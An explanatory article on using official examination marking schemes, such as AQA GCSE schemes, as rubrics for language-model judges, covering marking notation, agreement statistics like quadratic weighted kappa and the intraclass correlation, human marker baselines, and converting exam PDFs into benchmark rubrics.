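# Official examination marking schemes as the standard for automatic grading of long-form model answers

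## What a marking scheme contains and how examiners use it

A marking scheme sets out, question by question, what earns marks in an examination. The examining body writes it for its examiners, who mark candidates' written answers (their scripts), and many bodies publish it afterwards so that teachers and students can see how the marking worked. Researchers also use marking schemes to test language models. They have a model sit the examination, then give its answers and the marking scheme to another language model, the judge, which assigns the marks.

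Long answers are what make such a document necessary. If a question has one right answer of one word, a computer can compare the candidate's word with the key. That fails for an explanation of why a blocked artery leaves a patient breathless, because two good explanations may share hardly a phrase and a bad one may contain all the right terms. Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, call the set of all responses that a question could draw, good and poor, its "outcome space". Their test of a scheme is whether a marker can use it to evaluate every likely answer in that space. (GCSEs are the national subject examinations that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16.)

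*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) illustrates the basic arrangement for a judge. Each model received a single message containing the question, the marking scheme, the student's answer, and an instruction to mark the answer by the scheme and reply with one whole number in a fixed data format. If the student had worked by hand, the message also included an image of the working. The model returned only the mark, with no reasons and no breakdown by criterion (a criterion is one creditable point or step, with the marks it carries). The students were sitting mock examinations that the authors' company, Medly AI, had modelled on GCSE papers. To test a model instead of a student, an evaluator replaces the student's answer with the tested model's.

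One reason to use an official marking scheme rather than write criteria from scratch is that specialists have already done the work. AQA, one of the boards that set GCSEs, states in the front matter of its *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) that a lead assessment writer prepares each scheme and a panel of subject teachers considers it alongside the questions. The criteria also come with mark values, so evaluators don't have to decide how much a correct method is worth relative to a correct result. And because people sit these papers and examiners mark them, a model's score can be compared with human results. Fox and colleagues had marks from two qualified examiners for every answer in their set. The quality of the comparison depends on how well the judge understands the scheme, and some schemes are much easier to apply from the written text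 alone than others.

### Points, and the rules for awarding them

One Medly item asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, for two marks. Its scheme is points-based, meaning that it lists each creditable point and the marks it carries. A correct method, such as the prime factorisation of either number (84 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 7, or 126 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 7), earns M1, a method mark. An answer of 42, or 2 × 3 × 7 left unmultiplied, earns A1, an accuracy mark. A student who factorises 84 correctly and then answers 21 gets one mark. Fox and colleagues print a script in which the student used trial division and factor trees, combined the shared factors and circled 42. Both examiners and the AI marker gave it 2 out of 2.

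The two criteria don't cover every response, even for an item this small. If a student writes 42 and shows no working, the examiner needs the general rules that boards print at the front of their schemes. In its mathematics papers, AQA gives full marks to a correct response unless the question asks for working. An evaluator who copies only the lines for one question omits these rules and the key to the notation. The table below gives the main terms. Those down to the square brackets come from the mathematics scheme, and the last three come from AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/1H Paper 1 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2023).

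| Notation | Effect on the mark | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | Rewards a method that could lead to the correct answer | Dividing 240 by 1 + 3 to share it in the ratio 1 : 3 |
| A | Rewards an accurate result after a correct method | 180, in the same question |
| B | Stands independent of method | 8350, with no working needed |
| dep | Available only if the candidate has earned an earlier mark | A full method for 35% of 1,200, after a correct first step |
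| ft | "Follow through": rewards correct work on an earlier wrong result | Choosing Sue for her lower range after wrongly giving Alina's range as 21 |
| SC | "Special case": part credit for a common misinterpretation | 2 marks out of 3 for 780, where the answer is 420 |
| oe | "Or equivalent" | 0.5 for ½ |
| [82, 90] | Any value in the range, ends included | An estimate read from a graph |
| allow | Another wording that earns the mark | "Lack of chloroplasts" for "lack of chlorophyll" |
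| ignore | Neither earns the mark nor rules it out | "Lack of nutrients", in the same question |
| do not accept | Rules the mark out, even beside a correct answer | Bacteria that are "immune", where the answer is "resistant" |

These rules can give a wrong answer more marks than a right one. One four-mark question in the mathematics paper requires the candidate to multiply 9 by 25, subtract the product from 1,000 and find how many whole 60s fit into the remainder. The official answer is 12. AQA gives the example of a candidate who writes 1000 – 250 = 750, counts up in 60s to 720 and answers 12. This candidate gets two marks, losing the first method mark because there is no working for 250 and the accuracy mark because the board requires 12 "with no errors in working". Another candidate who finds 225 and 775 correctly, but slips while counting up and answers 13, gets three. A judge with only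 the official answer would probably rank the two the other way round.

The second candidate's marks also show how narrow the allowance for mistakes can be, since the scheme permits only one error in a build-up method. There is a similar allowance for follow-on errors, which are steps that are wrong only because they use an earlier wrong result. The mathematics scheme indicates this with the word "their", so "1000 – their 225" earns its mark even if the candidate's product was not 225, as long as it was below 1,000. In biology, AQA states the principle once for all calculations. A wrong value at one step doesn't rule out every later mark in the same part of a question, and the abbreviation "ecf" (error carried forward) extends the allowance from one part to the next.

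Wording can matter as much as arithmetic. In the mathematics paper, candidates asked to show that a certain total was impossible could earn the mark by writing that no whole number doubles to 19. Those who left out the word "whole" rightly got no mark, because 9.5 doubles to 19. In biology, the more common problem is hedging. AQA's principle for questions that require a set number of responses is "right + wrong = wrong", so a candidate who has to name two magnetic materials and answers iron, steel and tin gets one mark instead of two, because tin is not magnetic. Language models tend to give extra alternatives, and a lenient judge could easily miss this rule. The same scheme allows a tolerance of half a small square either way on graphs.

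### Levels and best fit

Medly's English item asks for either a description of a storm at sea or a story about an unexpected visitor. It carries 40 marks, 24 for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. Because the creditable points of a short story cannot be listed, the scheme is levels-based, meaning that it describes bands of quality and the examiner chooses the best fit. AQA's *GCSE English Language 8700/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2023) divides the marks for its writing task in the same way and gives the descriptors in full.

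AQA divides the marks for content and organisation into four levels of six marks, each split into an upper and a lower half. At Level 4, communication is "convincing and compelling" in the upper half (22 to 24 marks) and "convincing" in the lower half (19 to 21). At Level 3, it is "consistently" clear in the upper half and "generally" clear in the lower. Each half also has descriptors for tone, vocabulary, structure, ideas and paragraphing. Technical accuracy has four levels of four marks, with descriptors for punctuation, sentence forms, Standard English, spelling and vocabulary.

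AQA tells its examiners to read and annotate the answer, move up from the lowest level until a descriptor matches, and then choose a mark within that level. Answers seldom match one level in every respect, so strength in some qualities may make up for weakness in others. In the biology scheme, which has levels for its longer questions, an answer that is mostly Level 2 with a little Level 3 material belongs near the top of Level 2. Markers probably find it easier to choose a level than to choose a mark within it, as the assessment researchers Ayesha Ahmed and Alastair Pollitt have argued (cited in *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*).

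For that finer decision, AQA gives examiners standardising scripts, which are not part of the document. These are real answers already marked by the lead examiner, usually one for each level. Examiners judge whether a new answer is better than the example, worse, or about the same, and set the mark accordingly. The English scheme prints a short sample comment at every level for the longer reading questions, but none for the 40-mark writing task. A judge working from the PDF therefore has to interpret "compelling" without seeing any writing that AQA considers compelling.

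Fox and colleagues print part of a student's answer to the visitor question. Both examiners gave the answer 19 out of 40, a total that combines marks for content and accuracy. It could be made up of 11 for content and 8 for accuracy, or 13 and 6, which on AQA's descriptors would be rather different pieces of writing. Fox and colleagues' judge also returned a single total, so its agreement with the examiners' total wouldn't show whether its mark reflected the same strengths.

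### Better and worse ways to write a scheme

A marking scheme can give too little guidance to human examiners as well as to an automatic grader. Pollitt and colleagues sorted the schemes for 1,913 questions and sub-questions by how much they helped a marker. The questions came from five examination boards and covered geography, business studies, and design and technology. Ahmed and Pollitt later published a general version of this classification as *Improving Marking Quality through a Taxonomy of Mark Schemes* (2011).

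The weakest kind of marking scheme contains only a model answer. Pollitt and colleagues object that such an answer is "too good to serve as a useful comparator", since real answers are partial and untidy and markers need to know which parts of the model answer are essential. One business studies scheme illustrated its top level with an answer so complete that they feared markers would rarely award that level.

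For short answers they recommend moving from examples towards a principle, and they illustrate this with three schemes for a question on the meaning of "deforestation". The first has only "Removal of trees". The second adds other acceptable wordings, such as cutting down and burning. The third, for a two-mark version of the question, gives one mark for a definition without any reference to scale ("cutting down a tree") and two for one that covers the clearance of a whole forest area. A marker can use the third scheme to judge phrases that nobody listed. A list of answers that do *not* earn credit is a step between examples and a principle, useful mainly because it makes the question writer think about where the boundary lies. In the common-factor item, M1 is a principle with an example ("a correct method, e.g."), while A1 is a list of two acceptable forms.

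Essays raise a different problem, because one answer has several qualities. If a single set of levels covers them all, and a candidate has a rich vocabulary but chaotic paragraphs, the marker has little guidance on how to weigh one against the other. Separate scales help if the scheme specifies how much each counts. AQA's writing task has one scale for content, worth 24 marks, and another for accuracy, worth 16. But tone, vocabulary, structure and paragraphing still share the content scale, and "best fit" leaves their weighting to the examiner. Pollitt and colleagues prefer a third design, in which the levels describe success at the particular task. For a question on the causes and effects of cliff erosion, the levels run from description, through incomplete explanation, to a complete explanation of both.

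*Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review by AlphaPlus Consultancy for the examinations regulator Ofqual, collects the evidence on how the type of mark scheme affects marking, all of it from human markers. Tom Bramley compared examiners' marks with their team leaders' across 38 public examinations. He found closer agreement under points-based schemes for questions worth few marks, and under levels-based schemes for questions worth more than about ten. A later study by Black, Suto and Bramley found that points-based schemes did better throughout, but it didn't make clear how many marks its questions carried, so the two findings may not conflict. To explain Bramley's first result, AlphaPlus Consultancy plausibly suggests that examiners are more likely to make mistakes when checking a long answer against a great many possible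 points. Bramley urged caution because his high-mark levels-based questions came largely from a few subjects.

Redesigning the levels in a marking scheme seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, Anne Pinot de Moira compared nine features of levels-based schemes at a single board, including the number of levels, the spread of marks across them and whether the lowest level came first. None had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Pinot de Moira attributes most of the variation in reliability to the peculiarities of individual answers, some of which are simply hard to mark.

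### What examiners have besides the document

Ireland's State Examinations Commission tells teachers and students that its published marking schemes are "not intended to be standalone documents" (*Leaving Certificate 2015 Marking Scheme English Higher Level*, 2015). Examiners use the schemes after training in which they mark samples of student work and discuss the marks.

English practice is similar. Most examiners are current or former teachers, and according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), they average 20 years of teaching and 10 of examining. Before live marking begins, each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. At AQA, every examiner also studies scripts before a standardisation event, where they learn to apply the scheme in the same way. If the scripts contain acceptable answers that the draft scheme missed, those at the event decide how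 to mark them and AQA amends the scheme.

The published PDF is the amended version, so a judge gets some of the benefit of standardisation. The five worked cases for the question about 60s look like the product of rulings made at that stage, though AQA doesn't label them that way. An examiner who meets an unusual answer after the meeting has to refer it to the lead examiner, but a judge in the basic arrangement has nobody to ask for a ruling and must still return a number.

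Exam boards keep checking examiners' work while marking is under way. In on-screen marking, senior examiners choose some responses in advance, agree a mark for each, and these "seeds" are mixed at random into the examiner's queue. According to Ofqual, an examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may then go back over the earlier marking. On paper, examiners send samples to a more senior colleague. In the 2006 Cambridge Assessment examinations covered by *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, team leaders re-marked part of each examiner's allocation. An evaluator who has some answers with agreed marks could seed a judge's queue just as easily.

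Having two examiners mark every answer does little to make grades more accurate. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports Ofqual's estimate that, in English, double marking would help about one pupil in a hundred get the correct grade. Adding a third marker when the first two disagree widely would raise that to about four, but would require at least 2.5 times as many markers as the boards have. On one 16-mark business studies question, a second marker slightly lowered the chance of a correct grade. Double marking is useful for research because it shows how far apart two examiners' marks are, and so how close an automatic grader could reasonably come to either of them.

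Exam boards typically split scripts up so that one person marks many candidates' answers to the same question, as the official student guide *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026) explains. One reason, according to Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014), is that a marker who has read the whole script may carry an impression from one answer to the next. An automatic judge that receives one question at a time also avoids this problem.

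The judge also has no other candidates' scripts for comparison, which may matter more. AlphaPlus Consultancy describes a study by Elliott (2013) in which examiners thought aloud as they marked. They referred to the scheme often at first, but overall they relied more on comparing each script with the standardising scripts, scripts they had just marked, and an imagined typical answer for each level. Some changed earlier marks after reading a later script. They seemed to be trying mainly to put the scripts in the right order. If examiners usually mark essays this way, their marks depend only partly on the descriptors, and a judge that has only the descriptors is doing a different task.

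The evidence that training improves marking is weaker than one would expect from such elaborate procedures. In the same review, Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004) found little difference between markers who had attended a standardisation meeting and those who hadn't. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) found that training greatly improved accuracy on some questions and slightly worsened it on others. For shorter questions, trainee teachers were about as reliable as experienced examiners. A judge may therefore mark nearly as well without the meeting, at least where the criteria are explicit. Lacking the standardising scripts would matter more, because examiners mark levels-based questions by comparing answers with those scripts.

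Evaluators can make up part of that loss with marked examples, some of which boards publish separately. AQA's *GCSE English Language 8700/1 Answers and commentaries* (2025) has sample answers with a commentary on the marks they would receive. Evaluators first need to check that the material matches their version of the exam. AQA's *GCSE English Language* update for summer 2026 comes with a revised sample paper that reuses the June 2023 reading passage, about a boy and a hyena. In 2023 the opening question asked candidates to list four things about hyenas, and the scheme accepted any four from a long list. The revised paper includes a question with three printed options, only one of them correct, so a judge using the 2023 scheme would mark it by the wrong rules.

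## How agreement between markers is measured

After giving a judge the right scheme, an evaluator still has to measure how closely its marks match an examiner's. Suppose two markers mark the same six answers to a three-mark question. Marker A gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and marker B gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2. They agree on four of the six answers. That fraction is easy to understand, but it counts a gap of one mark the same as a gap of three, and it doesn't show whether B is harsh or just erratic. Five other statistics give more information, and a judge can do well on one of them and badly on another.

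### Size, direction and order

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the two marks, whichever way it goes. With a and b for the two markers' marks and n for the number of answers:

MAE = Σ|b − a| / n

A and B differ by one mark on two answers, so the MAE is 2/6, or 0.33 marks. Signed bias keeps the direction:

Bias = Σ(b − a) / n

Here the bias is −0.33, because B gave the lower mark both times. A judge that is too generous to half the answers and too harsh to the other half by the same amount has zero bias, however large its errors. A one-mark difference matters more on a three-mark question than on a 40-mark one, so researchers often divide both statistics by the maximum mark.

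Spearman's correlation (ρ) compares only the order in which two markers place the answers. The calculation ranks each marker's answers from lowest to highest, gives tied answers the average of the ranks they occupy, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Without ties, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A and B have ties, so they need the full calculation, which gives 0.89.

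A high correlation does not guarantee correct marks. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, points out that correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. This error would not affect a ranking, but on the German law scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass at 4, it would pass candidates who deserved a 1.

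### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which Fox and colleagues used for their GCSE answers, is sensitive to both order and level. It compares the squared gaps between two markers with the squared gaps that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared gap) / (expected mean squared gap)

"Chance" means that each marker keeps the same set of marks but assigns them to the answers at random. The expected squared gap is therefore the average over every pairing of one of A's marks with one of B's. The squared gaps for the 36 possible pairings average 78/36, or 13/6. The observed mean squared gap between A and B is 2/6, or 1/3, so QWK = 1 − (1/3)/(13/6) = 11/13, or about 0.85.

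Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and markers who do worse than chance get a negative value. Because of the squaring, one gap of three marks counts as much as nine gaps of one mark. The expected gap also equals the variance of A's marks, plus the variance of B's, plus the squared difference between their averages, which allows a second way of writing the formula:

QWK = 2 × covariance / (variance of a + variance of b + (difference in averages)²)

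A judge that ranks every answer correctly will still have a lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) if it marks more harshly than the examiner, or spreads its marks more widely or narrowly.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) use an extreme case to show why matching averages is not enough. Five essays are worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker gives them the same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match exactly, but the correlation is −1. The table also includes two other imaginary markers, one who gives every essay 16 and one who is always three marks too low.

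| Marks given to essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | MAE | Bias | Spearman | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 3.0 | −3 | 1 | 0.64 |

The marker who gives every essay 16 has the lowest MAE of the three but hasn't distinguished between the essays. A judge that has learned little more than an exam's usual range of marks can therefore have a fairly low MAE. The harsh marker has a larger MAE, but an evaluator could correct the scores by adding three marks to each.

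QWK can also mislead if an evaluator calculates it over several questions at once. For example, suppose one marker gives four answers to a two-mark question 1, 1, 2 and 2, and another gives the same answers 1, 2, 1 and 2. On a ten-mark question, the first gives four answers 9, 9, 10 and 10, and the second gives them 9, 10, 9 and 10. On each question the markers agree no better than chance, so QWK is 0. If the evaluator pools the eight answers, QWK rises to 0.98, because both markers give more marks on the question that carries more. Fox and colleagues avoided this by calculating QWK for each question and averaging the results, with more weight for questions worth more marks. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, pooled 291 marks on criteria worth between 0.5 and 4 marks each. Their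 figures are useful for comparing markers within the study, but it would be unwise to compare them with Fox and colleagues' figures.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers, as opposed to differences between markers or noise. It works for any number of markers. The form called ICC(2,1) treats the markers as a sample from a larger pool and describes the reliability of one marker's mark, not of a panel's average. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, gives a formula that comes to this for n answers and k markers:

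ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

R is k times the variance of the answers' average marks, C is n times the variance of the markers' averages, and E is the residual mean square, the variation not explained by differences between answers or between markers. For A and B, R is 2.33, C is 0.33 and E is 0.13, so the ICC is 2.20/2.53, or 0.87. Since C appears in the denominator, a consistently harsh marker lowers the ICC. Lin chose this form because judges in a benchmark need to assign the same scores, not just the same ranking.

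ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. Lin had six model judges, and no human markers, mark answers that six models had written to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The ICC was 0.466 on the six questions for which the examining body had published no more than an official answer, and 0.953 and 0.944 on two other groups of questions with more detailed schemes. The judges disagreed by similar amounts in all three groups, with an average gap between the highest and lowest judges' scores of 0.080 of full marks in the low-ICC group and 0.092 and 0.085 in the others. But the answers' average scores varied much less in the low-ICC group, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.221 and 0.233 in the others.

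A rough calculation shows that this is enough to account for the result. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, say 0.002, answers with a standard deviation of 0.043 give an ICC of about 0.48, and those with a standard deviation of 0.221 give about 0.96. The ICC can't show whether the low-ICC answers really were so alike or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

QWK has the same weakness, because a narrower spread of marks shrinks the gap expected by chance. Conversely, Fox and colleagues sampled answers from the full range of attainment, which probably raised QWK for both examiners and judges. An ICC or QWK from one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another set. Reporting the MAE as well helps to show whether a difference comes from the markers or the answers.

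### How closely human markers agree

None of these statistics has a value that counts as good for every exam. The usual standard is the human baseline, or how closely qualified markers agree with each other on the same answers. This agreement has long been low for essays. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many judges grade the same student papers and traced more than half of the variability in the grades to random error or the judges' individual preferences.

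The largest body of figures comes from seeds, the responses with an agreed or "definitive" mark that English boards use to check examiners. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them seeds. For each question, they took the average and standard deviation of the difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark. They added these up across the exam to calculate the chance that a candidate would get the grade the definitive marks would give. This ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one combined English language and literature qualification. The chance of getting a grade within one step of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Ofqual still relied on its research into these metrics in 2025, when it described marking as "generally good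 across the system" in reply to a parliamentary question.

The figure of 0.52 is not a measure of agreement between two markers. It also depends on the width of the grades, because a one-mark error changes a candidate's grade only at a grade boundary. It can make marking look less reliable than it is, since it counts any departure from the definitive mark as an error, even though another mark may be just as legitimate. However, the method assumes that seeds are about as hard to mark as other answers, so a board that chose easy seeds would look more consistent than it is.

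Agreement rates for single questions are closer to what someone evaluating an automatic grader would calculate. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, markers of six-mark questions gave exactly the same mark 46% to 75% of the time and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. Examiners in England had broadly similar rates in seven subjects.

Totals are more reliable than single answers because some errors cancel out. If the marking error on each of three 80-mark papers has a standard deviation of 1.6 marks, or 2%, and the errors are independent, the error in the total out of 240 has a standard deviation of about 2.8 marks, or 1.2%. A consistently harsh marker's errors don't cancel out, because they are all in the same direction.

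Averaging over markers has an even stronger effect. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) put the same one-hour question into the contracts examinations of 16 US law schools and sent copies of 80 answers to the professors, who graded them on a five-point scale. According to Nagl, there were 17 professors and they had no scoring guide. A single professor's grade had an intraclass correlation of .58, while the panel's average grade had a reliability of .96. The standard formula for the reliability of an average, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), also gives .96 when r = .58 and k = 17. The professors evidently shared a common standard, even though their individual grades were quite unreliable.

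A marking scheme can bring markers into closer agreement. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested this on 16 student scripts from a mock examination in administrative law in Munich. Six markers had only the model solution, while eight others also had a points-based scheme and a table for converting points into grades. On the 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 5.25 points apart without the scheme and 2.94 points apart with it. This gap tends to grow with the number of markers, and the group with the scheme was larger, so the comparison, if anything, understates the benefit. The average standard deviation, which depends less on group size, fell from 2.01 to 1.08.

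The group averages don't show any of this, since they were 6.07 without the scheme and 5.89 with it. Every corrector who had the scheme gave one weak script a 2 or a 3, while those without it gave anything from 0 to 6, but the script's average was 2.25 in one group and 2.5 in the other. The study is small. The course instructor had also refined the scheme over many years, so one written in a hurry might improve agreement less.

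### How a judge can exceed the human baseline

On the GCSE English answers, the best judge had an average QWK of 0.75 with the two examiners, who had a QWK of 0.65 with each other. This higher agreement would be expected from a marker with less random error than the examiners.

Suppose an examiner's mark is X = T + e. T is the mark that a very large panel of examiners would give on average, and e is this examiner's error on this answer. Two examiners with independent errors have only T in common, so the covariance of their marks is the variance of T. If they are equally noisy, the correlation between them is

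r = var(T) / var(X)

which is the reliability of a single examiner. Now take a marker with no noise, who always gives T. The covariance with an examiner's marks is again var(T), but one of the two sets of marks is now free of error, so the correlation is

var(T) / √(var(T) × var(X)) = √r

If r is 0.65, the noise-free marker correlates with each examiner at about 0.81. QWK has a slightly lower ceiling of 2r / (1 + r), or 0.79, because the noise-free marks are less spread out than the examiner's. An imperfect judge can still correlate with an examiner at more than 0.65. If it tracks the same T with independent errors and has a reliability of q, the correlation is √(rq), which exceeds r whenever q does.

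By the same reasoning, a judge's agreement with very noisy markers says little about how well it grades. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, pairs of markers had an average rank correlation of 0.05 on the Durham physics essays, so even a noise-free marker would reach a correlation of only about 0.23 with any one of them.

A judge can exceed the baseline by having less random error than a single examiner. That is useful, but T is only what examiners have in common, which may include shared biases. Suppose that 50% of the variance in examiners' marks comes from the merit of the answer, 15% from a shared bias towards long answers and 35% from individual noise. The examiners then correlate with each other at 0.65. A judge that measures merit perfectly and ignores length correlates with each of them at √0.50, or 0.71. A judge that reproduces both the merit and the bias reaches 0.81, so it scores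 higher despite being the worse marker. Klein and Hart found that an answer's average grade correlated .56 with its length and .25 with the quality of its handwriting. Longer answers may well have been better, but the credit for handwriting is harder to defend.

The argument also depends on the judge's errors being independent of the examiner's, which they are not if the judge has learned from that examiner's marks. Tonmoy and colleagues trained a model on one course examiner's marks for undergraduates' handwritten answers, then had two other faculty members regrade the test answers. The model's QWK with the examiner was 0.727, while the average for pairs of humans was 0.551. They attribute the model's higher agreement to its calibration to the examiner's training marks. The two other faculty members had no opportunity to learn from those marks.

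Correlations and averages also don't show how well a judge marks rare answers. A judge could mark ordinary scripts with less noise than the examiners and still fail an unusual but valid solution that both examiners would credit.

### Comparing like with like

Many studies compare the judge with the average of several markers, but compare individual markers only with each other. Nagl found this mismatch repeatedly in evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers. The mismatch favours the judge, because an average is less noisy than a single mark and therefore easier to agree with. The table shows the effect for examiners with a reliability of 0.65, under the same assumptions as before.

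| Marker | Correlation with one examiner | Correlation with the average of three examiners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another examiner | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Noise-free marker | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A judge that correlated at 0.74 with the average of three examiners would seem to beat a human baseline of 0.65, even though it did no better than a fourth examiner would have. To avoid this error, evaluators can leave out each human marker in turn and compare both that marker and the judge with the average of the rest. With only two examiners, they can compare the judge with each one separately, as Fox and colleagues did, but two is still a small sample of the examiners who might have marked the paper.

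Comparing a correlation with an average grade to a correlation between two markers can be misleading, as Klein and Hart's figures show. A combination of students' law school admission test scores and the length of their answers, which requires no reading of the answers, correlated .68 with the professors' average grade. The comparable figure for a single professor, correlated with the average of the others, would have been about .74. The correlation between two individual professors was .58, which makes the combination look better than a professor.

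## Converting a published scheme into a rubric for a model

Examination boards lay out their marking schemes for people to read. The questions may be in one PDF, the solutions in another and a table for candidates to fill in on a separate answer sheet. Evaluators convert these documents into a rubric, a structured record of each question's official answer, criteria and marks. A mistake in the rubric affects every judge in the same way, so close agreement between judges wouldn't reveal it.

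Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) converted 13 exam papers from high school physics olympiads held in 2024 and 2025 into HiPhO, a benchmark of 360 problems with 519 sub-questions. Experts checked every question against its answer. Lin's tool, ANY-TO-BENCH, uses a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read each exam's documents once and extract the questions, answer formats and rubrics. Cheaper models can then do all the marking. Lin used the tool on 164 exam papers from three Taiwanese national examinations, with 7,121 questions in total.

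### From the PDFs to separate questions

Even getting the official documents can be difficult. In February 2026, the website of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) still had no solutions or marking schemes. Huang took them from an unofficial archive for *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), as Yu and colleagues had done. Huang also saved copies of the question papers in case the organisers changed them without notice.

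Yu and colleagues then used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the PDFs into plain text, with the formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. They had experts correct the errors. Even a lost minus sign can change what earns a mark. Tremblay Taillon and Langlais, in *eSciBench*, tested 13 extraction programs on 100 scientific articles and found that extraction was far from solved. Huang had only three problems to convert and prepared the text by hand, without OCR.

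Figures need separate treatment. Huang cropped out empty background and split two-panel figures because the model under test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, uses a fixed number of tokens for each image. Huang didn't measure whether this affected the scores. Lin's public dataset, *taiwan exams*, includes written descriptions of the figures. For a bar chart of chemicals in bees' brains, the description gives dopamine as about 7 and 8 at two stages of foraging and about 2 to 3 at the others. With this description, a model that can't see images can attempt the question, but it no longer has to read the graph. If GPT-5.6 Sol misread a bar when writing the description, the error would become part of the question.

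The next step is to match each question to its answer. Yu and colleagues did this by question number, and experts then corrected any mismatches. Each question also has to make sense by itself. In one Taiwanese biology paper, a passage about the lining of the small intestine introduces three questions, and the dataset repeats the passage in all three records. HiPhO's "context" field serves the same purpose and can include earlier sub-questions. Huang had to copy a table from the answer sheet into the question because one sub-question told candidates to complete it.

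Carrying the printed context forward isn't always enough. To apply an allowance for follow-on errors, the judge also needs the candidate's own earlier answer.

Yu and colleagues also edited the questions. They split joint requests, so that "Find the speed and acceleration" became two numbered instructions, and they added the required units. They did this so that models wouldn't lose marks for forgetting a part or for a trivial mismatch of units. They maintain that specifying units doesn't change the difficulty, which seems right for most questions. But students had to remember both parts of a joint request without the numbering, and if a scheme has a mark for the correct unit, the model no longer has to work out the unit to get it. The Taiwanese dataset leaves at least some joint questions whole. One asks which cells secrete testosterone and which hormone stimulates them, with two marks for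 each part.

### From scheme lines to criteria

HiPhO rewrites every line of a marking scheme in the form "Award xx pt if the answer ...". One criterion shown in the documentation for the benchmarking toolkit EvalScope awards 0.1 points only if the answer obtains the correct value γ = −1, and the next does the same for δ = 4. A judge can check such criteria one at a time.

This form works less well for rules that connect one line with another. Medly's question about the highest common factor of 84 and 126 shows the difficulty. A literal conversion would produce two criteria:

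- Award 1 pt if the answer shows a correct method, such as the prime factorisation of either number.
- Award 1 pt if the answer gives 42.

A candidate who wrote only "42" would get one mark from this rubric but two under AQA's general rule for correct answers without working. The converter would have to add that rule to the rubric or build it into the scoring, as HiPhO does by giving full marks for a correct final answer. Marks that depend on earlier marks need similar care.

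Some schemes include several complete solutions to the same problem. Yu and colleagues found alternatives in four of their papers. The rubric has to keep these as separate lists, because a merged list would require a candidate to solve the problem in every way.

For levels-based schemes, ANY-TO-BENCH stores each criterion with its possible levels. One Chinese essay worth 25 marks has a single criterion with 26 levels, one for each mark from 0 to 25. The examining body is unlikely to have described 26 distinct levels of quality, so the conversion has probably spread a few broad bands over the individual marks. If so, the rubric looks more precise than the guidance behind it.

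### Missing schemes and excluded questions

Only seven of HiPhO's 13 exam papers, those from the International, Asian, European and Nordic-Baltic olympiads, have official marking schemes. The other six, from two contests in the Pearl River Delta region and the US mechanics contest F=MA, have official answers but no criteria for partial credit. Yu and colleagues left out some contests, including the Chinese Physics Olympiad, because there were no human scores for comparison. According to the *HiPhO* dataset page, they added the Chinese olympiad's 2025 final in November 2025.

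The Taiwanese papers also vary in how much marking guidance they give. Lin counts 310 questions that need a judge. For 32, the source gives at most a reference answer. Another 105 have one criterion with two levels, effectively right or wrong; 116 have one criterion with more than two levels; and 57 have several criteria.

Examining bodies often don't release official answers for essays and translations. This was true of eight of the 24 questions in Lin's experiment. Three of the eight did have criteria and levels, so a judge could apply a standard without an example that met it, but the other five had no criteria or levels either.

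Drawing and experimental work have marking schemes, but most models can't produce what the schemes reward. Yu and colleagues excluded these items. The table shows the marks this removed from the seven affected papers. It omits the separate 20-mark experimental exams at the International, Asian and European olympiads, which models also didn't take.

| Paper | Full marks | Drawing | Experiment | Left for models |
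| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International 2025 | 30 | 0.6 | – | 29.4 |
| International 2024 | 30 | 0.7 | – | 29.3 |
| European 2025 | 30 | 1 | – | 29 |
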